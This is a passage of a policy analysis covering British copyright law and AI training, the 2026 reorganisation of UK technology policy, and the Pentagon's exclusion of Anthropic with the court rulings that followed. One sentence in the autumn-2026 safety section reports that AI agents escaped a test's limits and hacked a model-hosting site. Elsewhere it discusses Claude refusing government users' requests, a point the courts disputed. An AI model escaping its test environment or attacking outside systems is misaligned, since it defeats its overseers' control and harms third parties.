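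Making it easier to opt out answers one objection but strengthens the other, though perhaps less than Ilott's account implies. Much of the material on the web belongs to people who would not mind its use, or whom developers could not trace to ask, and the exception would still let developers use it. It would not give them the news, novels and music that owners can sell, which the government expected owners to withdraw first. So the exception might have been useful to developers without giving them what they most wanted.

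Ilott also described a problem that changing the default would not solve. If a blogger quotes a paragraph from a novel in a review, nothing in the page marks that paragraph as the novelist's, so a crawler cannot tell that the novelist has opted out. Nandy concluded that the government had no workable opt-out proposal.

### The report and the estimates of March 2026

On 18 March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out and would not take it up "at this time". It also chose not to extend British copyright law to models trained abroad. The alternatives it mentioned included a narrower exception for science and research, and a compulsory licence under which developers would pay for everything they used. It promised to gather more evidence on all these questions. Days earlier, the Lords committee had published a report that found the law neither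 outdated nor in need of reform and instead blamed widespread unlicensed use, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026).

In the impact assessment, the government estimates that wider use of AI could add £55–140 billion to the economy in 2030, a range it derived from OECD work and called highly uncertain. It also estimates that the AI sector, worth about £12 billion in 2024, could contribute £20–90 billion in 2030. Six years of growth at 10 per cent a year would turn £12 billion into £21 billion, and growth at 40 per cent would turn it into £90 billion. The creative industries were worth £146 billion in 2024, but £62 billion of that was software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers, so part of the AI sector is counted in both figures. Without that category, the creative industries were worth £84 billion.

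None of these figures estimates what a change in copyright law would do. The government put no money values on the costs and benefits of the four options because it lacked good evidence on matters such as the size of the licensing market, how many owners would opt out, and how far the law hampers smaller British companies that adapt existing models. The outcome of the American court cases, more than 70 by the report's count, could also change where companies train models and whether they pay. Several of the surveys the government used came from interested parties, including one commissioned by Microsoft and another by a technology trade association that favours exceptions.

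There is clearer evidence for a narrower claim, that copyright law hinders building AI much more than using it. The government knew of no frontier model (one of the most advanced) being trained in British data centres, and it said the present law effectively prohibits training foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. Britain's share of the world's notable models fell from about 11 per cent in 2010–14 to none in 2025, although computing capacity and energy costs may explain some of the fall. Among businesses in general, only about 1 per cent said copyright risk was preventing or delaying their use of AI. The share of businesses using AI rose from 16 to 25 per cent during 2025 with the law unchanged.

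On the scale that Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck proposed, the present law would score about −2 or −3 against the aim of training large models in Britain, and no worse than −1 against spreading AI through the economy. Option 1 would have threatened the second aim more than the first. If British copyright rules applied to every model on the market, some American companies might withdraw theirs, which would harm users. The government rejected Option 1 largely for this reason, even though four fifths of the responses supported it.

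Britain has formally met two of the three conditions for counting a conflict as reduced. Every office tells companies that they need permission, and the government has kept both its AI aims and its promise to creators. But ministers have said they may still change the law, so a publisher negotiating a licence and a start-up choosing where to train its models have to guess what the rule will be.

### Copyright as a reason not to pass a safety law

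In autumn 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in Andy Burnham's government, used copyright law to argue against legislating on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could evade human control. He was under pressure to introduce a bill. At the Labour Party conference he said that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it "illegal to develop a frontier large language model". He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reported the remarks and lawyers' reactions in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

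John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating English law. Training is lawful if the developer owns or has licensed the material. A developer who copies without permission is unlikely to be committing a crime but risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Buyers took the minister to mean that licences for such large collections are difficult and expensive to obtain. The impact assessment supports that point.

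Copyright law is badly targeted as a safety measure, though, because it depends on whether a developer has permission to copy, and an owner can sell that permission to a reckless developer as readily as to a careful one. It requires no testing or security against theft, and it doesn't apply to a model trained on data that the developer owns.

Copyright law also does little about models from abroad, which are the ones people in Britain use. The picture library Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain. The court held that a model trained elsewhere could in principle be an infringing copy if it contained the works, but found that Stable Diffusion did not. That ruling was still under appeal in March 2026, when the government decided to protect its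 adoption aim by leaving the law on foreign models unchanged, so that British users would not lose access to them. Six months later, its AI minister presented copyright as protection against the most dangerous foreign models.

A better argument for Narayan is that if nobody trains frontier models in Britain, a law about training there would bind nobody for now, and drafting it would use up parliamentary time. But that is a reason to write the law about something else, such as what a company must show before it offers a powerful model to people in Britain, and not a reason to think the danger has been dealt with.

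Copyright can also get in the way of safety. Some public bodies told the government they worried about infringement when using AI tools for public tasks, and the March report gives the example of software that must analyse online content to find harmful material. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest, argued in the consultation that a broad exception would improve AI safety. A duty to disclose training data might have served both creators and safety. At the January session the committee's chair, Barbara Keeley, linked it to the sexualised images of women and children that people had made with the chatbot Grok, and mentioned a growing view that nobody can fully assess such risks without knowing what a model was trained on. The Commons had rejected Kidron's version of that duty in 2025, and the March report proposed working on best practice first.

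Another problem with relying on copyright law to limit AI training is that the people who may change it will not be thinking about safety. The government still lists copyright exceptions among its options and would judge them by their effects on growth and on creators' incomes. The better Britain does at attracting model training, the weaker Narayan's case for having no safety law becomes. If a later government passes the exception that developers want, it will remove the barrier Narayan described, and no legal limit on frontier training will replace it unless the government passes a safety law at the same time.

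## Britain: the technology department created in 2023 and abolished in 2026

Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023 to put science, AI and digital policy under one Cabinet minister. Andy Burnham abolished it within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026. He divided most of its work between three parts of government and moved AI strategy to the offices that serve the prime minister and the Cabinet. Britain has therefore tried two coordination mechanisms in less than four years, and the problems that the first left unsolved remain under the second.

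### One department for AI

DSIT held AI and intellectual property policy from the start. Sunak placed the AI Safety Institute there when he founded it in November 2023 to test advanced models. In July 2024 the new Labour government added the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs digital services for the whole of government and later absorbed i.AI, the government's in-house AI team. By then, an AI company could go to one department with questions about testing, copyright or selling to the state.

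DSIT had less influence over decisions that other bodies made. Britain has no general AI law, so existing regulators apply the rules they already have, and many of them answer to other departments. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked how Britain manages risk at the design stage, Narayan, the AI minister, replied that developers are subject to existing rules such as privacy law, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. Some coordination did not need a lead ministry. In January 2026, the technology secretary, the chancellor and the business secretary wrote jointly to press the financial regulators on AI. The Bank of England's reply, *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026), went to all three nine weeks later.

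The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how British government works, thought well of DSIT and opposed its abolition. But Dunlop, making the institute's case in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, concedes that the department at first struggled to exert influence across government and that taking over digital government caused early problems. Two months before DSIT was abolished, its most senior official told the Commons Public Accounts Committee that most deadlines for improving government's own use of AI had slipped from early 2026 to that autumn or later. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), the main reasons were the allocation of resources and the need to embed the work across government. Resource allocation is an ordinary cause of delay, but the need to embed the work may reflect DSIT's dependence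 on departments it did not control.

The institute was DSIT's clearest success. It survived a change of government, and in June 2026 a speaker in a Lords debate counted it among the things Britain does well (Hansard, 2026). In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office. These changes brought the institute closer to the security ministries and narrowed the safety aim, though less than the new name suggested, because the institute went on studying whether people could lose control of AI systems.

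Labour promised a law on the most powerful AI models in July 2024 but did not pass one before DSIT closed. In January 2026 Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick asked in the Lords for a timetable (Hansard, 2026), and in June Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, opened a Lords debate on whether there was a case for a bill. When DSIT closed, ministers were still weighing how far they could regulate without deterring investment, according to The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026).

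DSIT could delay this bill without a veto from anyone outside the department. It was responsible both for safety and for attracting AI companies, so it could postpone choosing between them without outsiders seeing the argument. It is hard to know how much of the delay came from the department's own caution and how much from the prime minister's office or worry about Washington. But giving one ministry both aims evidently does not make it choose between them.

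### The split

Burnham's government published the main allocations on 22 July 2026 in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Seven weeks passed before three Cabinet ministers set out the details in a letter, which Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported. Together they give this division:

| New home | Work received |
|---|---|
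| Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with the Cabinet Office | AI strategy, the AI Security Institute, AI adoption across the civil service |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) | AI growth, investment and infrastructure, semiconductors, science and innovation |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | GDS, online safety, cyber security, telecoms, responsibility for the privacy regulator |
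| Prime minister's office and the Treasury, jointly | AI Economics Institute |

Even then, a "small number of policy areas" had not been assigned to a department, and some staff did not know where they would work. The fact sheet did not mention intellectual property.

Narayan kept the AI brief and rose in rank. When he wrote to a Lords committee in November 2025, he was a parliamentary under-secretary, the most junior kind of minister (Narayan, 2025, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*). He is now a minister of state in both the Cabinet Office and BIST and attends Cabinet, though he has no department of his own. He is the first Cabinet-level minister with the AI title, as several accounts note, but under DSIT a secretary of state with a whole department had already spoken for AI in Cabinet.

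The other new element is the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. According to the government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, it directs and carries out the AI strategy and leads on adoption across the public sector. Its chair is Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser who had just left his post as science minister, and he reports directly to the prime minister. Narayan leads the Taskforce, which reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and sits in the office of Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. The Taskforce was promoted as having clear accountability, but its leadership and reporting lines involve many senior people.

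Ministers modelled the AI Taskforce on the Vaccines Taskforce of the Covid years, whose single, shared aim was to get vaccines quickly. The AI Taskforce has to serve aims that sometimes conflict. The remit announced in July consisted almost entirely of growth and better public services. By October Narayan was describing the taskforce's work as seizing the benefits of AI while being resilient to its risks.

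### The case for and against

The government argued that technology is not a separate sector of the economy, so the work belongs in the departments where it has the most direct effect. Research should belong with the people who help firms grow, and online safety with the people who deal with broadcasters. AI strategy went to the centre of government instead, because it concerns every department and because, in the government's view, a unit that answers to the prime minister can get results that a single ministry cannot.

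Dunlop replied that DSIT could consider AI together with other technologies, infrastructure and the government's own digital strategy, and that three departments with wider briefs would find this much harder. Neither of the AI minister's two departments has GDS, which includes the government's AI team. GDS had itself struggled to change how departments worked when it was in the Cabinet Office, so being at the centre of government does not guarantee that a unit can do this. Reorganisation can also cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. Dunlop argued that if Burnham thought DSIT was weak, he should have backed it.

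The point about GDS seems the strongest of these, since it rests on something that happened. It is not conclusive, because no prime minister had made GDS's work a personal priority when it was at the Cabinet Office. The dispute is partly about whether influence comes from the prime minister's attention or from holding the relevant powers in one place. Moving closer to the prime minister helps in the first case, for as long as that attention lasts, but in the second case the split reduced influence.

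### Copyright without a clear owner

Copyright was an early test of the reorganisation, which separated it from AI. At DSIT, Viscount Camrose was minister for both in 2023, and Narayan took on both in September 2025. In October 2025 Parallel Parliament recorded the AI minister answering a question about copyright and AI training. In July 2026 World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister* noted that intellectual property was missing from the new brief. In August 2026 intellectual property went to Chris McDonald, the minister for science, innovation and investment, according to World IP Review's *UK appoints ex-engineer as new intellectual property Minister*. McDonald works in BIST and the health department.

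On 27 August BIST answered Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The petition had passed 10,000 signatures, the number that obliges the government to respond. BIST promised further work, so it appeared to be in charge of the issue.

Caroline Dinenage chairs the Commons committee that oversees DCMS. On 13 October she wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, that it remained unclear which minister and department led on AI and copyright, although DCMS had said it would work with others. She also asked when the government would start its consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's face or voice), which it had scheduled for the summer, and whether an interim report on labelling AI-generated content would still appear that autumn. She asked for a reply by 30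 October. No public reply was easy to find by early December, though ministers may have sent one.

The split is only partly to blame for this, since DSIT had also been missing deadlines and had not settled the copyright dispute. But the split left no obvious person to hold responsible. The Data (Use and Access) Act had also stopped putting pressure on the government, because it set no deadline after the one the government met in March.

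The separation also matters for safety. Breese reported Narayan's argument that Britain needs no superintelligence law. That argument relies on copyright law, which another minister now oversees. In its August reply, BIST wrote that any change to copyright law must be workable and support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy, but it did not include safety among these requirements.

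### The safety announcements of autumn 2026

Pressure on safety policy grew during the same weeks. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask for the government's view of the incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), also raised a conflict of interest at ARIA, a public research funding agency whose chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a job at Anthropic. DSIT would have answered both parts of the letter, but McDonald (2026) replied for BIST on ARIA and left the safety questions to the AI minister.

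Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, also wrote a letter about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) confirmed in reply that no letter on the subject had gone to Cabinet colleagues the week before, but that an article had appeared in The Times. British ministers normally get collective agreement for a policy by writing to colleagues, and a newspaper article does not commit other departments to anything.

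In a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) reported that the institute was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, and that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. The government would extend that work urgently. It was also planning, with the National Cyber Security Centre, DCMS and the institute, how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, such as reporting of near misses, were under consideration.

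This is reasonable evidence that coordination from the centre helps. One minister spoke for work that involved 18 departments, and the incident plan brought together bodies that the July split had placed in different parts of government. However, the plan had not yet been carried out, and the statement contained no commitment to legislate on frontier models.

In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) defended the emphasis on institutions by citing the factory inspectorate of 1833. Narayan argued that earlier laws had achieved little for children in the mills because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. That is true, but the four inspectors had a new Factory Act to enforce, and the AI Security Institute has no comparable power. In a statement that day, Narayan described ministers working with the companies and the American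 government to "retain access" to models before release. Ministers must negotiate to keep this access, so a company can withdraw it.

### The prime minister takes the chair

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) thought that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed how uncertain this was. The next day Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, and published his own letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*. Byrne (2026) gives a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

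Burnham set out four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek international agreement on them. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, including protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It also announces a new AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham would chair.

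The institute's warning went from its directors to the prime minister to Parliament in a day. The new structure probably helped, but it may not have been necessary. Sunak gave the institute plenty of attention while it belonged to DSIT, and Burnham credited him with founding it. On 30 November the page carrying the directors' letter still described the institute as part of DSIT.

The Cabinet committee is better evidence of what had been missing. A taskforce can advise and a minister who attends Cabinet can argue, but a Cabinet committee can take decisions that bind every department. Burnham made it responsible for both using AI's opportunities and managing its dangers. He created it four months after moving AI to the centre of government, which suggests that under the July arrangements ministers had no good place to settle arguments about AI, although AI's rapid advance might have prompted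 the committee anyway.

Domestic law changed much less. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, but announced no bill on frontier models. The amendment to the cyber bill announced that day would commit the government to reviewing whether the new security rules should cover its own services. The announcement came days after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. For now, companies that run essential services face legal duties that may not apply to government departments.

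### How much four months can show

A reorganisation causes confusion about responsibilities at once, while any gain from better decisions would take a year or more to show. A comparison made in December 2026 will therefore tend to favour DSIT, just as one made in mid-2023 would probably have favoured the arrangement it replaced.

Too much else changed as well. Britain got a new prime minister, AI agents began causing serious incidents, and developers started asking governments to intervene. DSIT might have produced the October statement under the same pressure. The earlier period also wasn't a pure test of a single ministry, because the prime minister had his own AI adviser, Clifford, for part of it.

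The split left a select committee chair unsure, twelve weeks later, who was responsible for AI and copyright. Dunlop had predicted this kind of confusion. The split did not weaken the institute in any way visible from outside. Britain had no law on frontier models under either arrangement, so the lack of one is poor evidence for either side. The new Cabinet committee will be easier to judge once it has to make a decision that would leave a department with less money or power, such as whether the cyber rules will bind government services.

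## United States: the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In early 2026, the US Defense Department used its legal powers to exclude Anthropic, whose Claude models it had used for about two years, and President Trump extended the ban to every federal agency. In Britain, by contrast, no department could impose its view of AI on the others. Many US agencies cut their ties with Anthropic within days, but two of them were reportedly using its newest model by April. Two federal courts then reached opposite results under different laws.

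### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, announced a deal to offer Anthropic's Claude to all three branches. Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* reported that Claude was the only AI model in classified defence systems at the time of the ban.

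Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the software itself picks a target and launches a strike. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

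In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

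Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. Accepting Anthropic's limits on these uses would have changed little about what the Pentagon did, but it would have let a supplier set rules stricter than the law.

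Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

### Three orders and two statutes

The next day, Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal findings.

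A supply chain risk designation keeps a supplier's products out of government purchases, whether the supplier sells directly or through another contractor. Hegseth used two statutes, and the differences between them largely explain the court rulings. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sets out the requirements of the second statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

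| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may act | Defense Secretary | Head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
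| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Main safeguard | Consultation inside the department and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which an urgent security interest can delay |
| Result in court | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

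Neither statute supports everything that Trump and Hegseth announced. Section 3252 does not let the Defense Secretary keep a company out of other agencies, and the 2018 law covers an agency's own contracts and the subcontracts that serve them. Trump's post cited no statute, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

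### Agencies that stopped and agencies that started

Federal agencies acted on Trump's order faster than they carry out most AI policy. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service the same day, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury, the State Department and the housing finance agency stopped using the company's models, and the Department of Homeland Security set up firewall blocks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. Offices of the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing body, also removed the company's products, though Lin's order does not name them.

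The Pentagon's own conduct was harder to reconcile with the label. On 24 February Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memo calling the company an unacceptable national security threat. On 4 March, a day after the formal findings, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

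A government can reasonably negotiate with a supplier it distrusts if a new contract would remove the reason for distrust. But the Pentagon told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. If so, the deal that Michael thought was close would not have removed that risk.

The conflict became clearer in April. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, senior White House officials discussed working with Amodei on it. Around that time, news outlets reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks before.

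Lin had suspended Trump's order on 26 March, so NASA was free to reverse its decision. The National Security Agency's actions are harder to explain because it belongs to the Defense Department, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The six-month phase-out could justify keeping an old model, but hardly adopting a new one. Lin was relying on press reports here, though the government gave her no evidence to explain them.

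### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She also found that the government had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand, and that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk.

Her finding on motive rested partly on Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic dealt with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had not called Anthropic's limits a security problem in the two years they had been in place.

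The government's technical argument also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied with detailed evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. A week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future updates. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

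The Pentagon had skipped its own checks. Its regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He said that his office had taken over such assessments after reorganisations in 2025, but nobody had amended the regulation. The statute also requires the Defense Secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, and Hegseth's letters to the committees mentioned none. The Pentagon completed the paperwork within three business days of Hegseth's announcement. These steps are a small coordination mechanism because they bring in an official from outside the negotiation and give Congress a reason to ask questions.

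Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and blocked both Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She also found that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully by cutting off Anthropic. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

### The Washington ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began by noting that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude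 in a military operation abroad.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority read those words to include a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks, even if it means well. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might be unable to switch off a deployed model, but the Pentagon would need new versions, and the company would shape each of them.

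Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deceit. On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

The dissent is more convincing about the law's purpose, but the majority has a valid point about its wording, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in the earlier law. But the majority's reading is very broad. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it a "black box". Both descriptions fit every large AI model, and most suppliers train their models to refuse some requests. If these traits are enough to justify a designation, the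 Pentagon could probably designate any supplier of large AI models.

The two courts also disagreed about motive, although both argued from the order of events. Katsas observed, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin observed that Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years without suffering for it, and that Hegseth first mentioned a designation after the dispute reached the press. The final refusal was public, so the dates alone can't show which explanation is right. Michael's complaints about the press favour Lin's explanation. Hegseth's announcement supports both, since he attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and repeated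 the demand for every lawful use.

### Which rules apply now

Both rulings can stand because Congress assigned review of the two laws to different courts. Only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under the 2018 law, and it said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, whose definition is narrower. Winning one of the two cases was enough for the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it in their other work.

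The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, while the D.C. Circuit saw no causal link between the speech and the exclusion. Formally, the two courts were reviewing different orders, but Hegseth made both designations at the same time and in the same dispute.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because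 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample from which to predict. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's first injunction in April, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that the government would probably also appeal against Lin's final ruling.

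### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and a company that keeps a say over how the tools it sells are used gains power over operations without answering to voters. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may keep control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on. The appeals court majority also took this argument seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern that overly constrained models could shut down and cause important operations to fail.

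Two episodes gave some support to the concern. Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits only if the Pentagon called the company in real time, which would be awkward in a war. In January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But nothing in Lin's record shows that the company tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to it.

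The counterargument is that Congress created the label for hostile suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger covered by the earlier law as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Axios notes that such penalties usually fall on companies from adversarial countries, such as Huawei. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the legislative history of the 2018 law points to different threats from the one the majority found. The Pentagon could also have bought elsewhere if it disliked Anthropic's terms. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers.

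Buying from other companies would not have fully removed Claude, because contractors had built it into their own products for the military. The majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to a slow inquiry into each contractor's use. Lin pointed to ordinary rules that restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred, and noted that Michael had not raised the problem in his memo. Those rules exempt many off-the-shelf products, so they might have left some Claude-based software in place. The Pentagon therefore had a reasonable aim that ordinary purchasing rules might not have fully met, but it could have pursued that aim without a government-wide ban or barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

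### The safety aim and the adoption aim

The exclusion probably did not undercut a national safety aim. Such an aim has to be the government's own, and the two limits were a private company's policy. The Pentagon did not adopt them, and in his January memo Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism". Like copyright law in Britain, a company's terms of use are a poor substitute for a safety rule, because they bind only that company's customers. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, which announced an agreement with it within hours of the ban.

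The exclusion could still make AI less safe by discouraging suppliers from giving unwelcome advice. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rested partly on its technical judgement that Claude would make mistakes, and any government buyer has reason to want such warnings. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Defense Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. These employees have an interest in the outcome, and nobody has yet shown that a supplier kept quiet because of the exclusion. Anthropic continued to brief agencies about the dangers and uses of Mythos, though by then the injunction was protecting it.

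The harm to adoption is easier to document. The Trump administration wants federal agencies to use more AI, and GSA had arranged to make Claude available to all of them. The ban removed a product that agencies had chosen, and the government's concessions showed that Hegseth's order to contractors had no legal basis. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and trade associations told Lin that their members were ending contracts and freezing partnerships. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors even less certain of what counts as a risk.

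The damage was limited because agencies that gave up Claude could still use other AI. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model and kept its contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The March orders score about −2 for the adoption aim on Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck's scale, since they disrupted work across the government without making AI unavailable. The Pentagon designation on its own scores closer to −1. The lasting harm may be that agencies and contractors hesitate to build their work around any model they could lose in a political dispute, but that is hard to measure.

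### Courts as a way to settle the conflict

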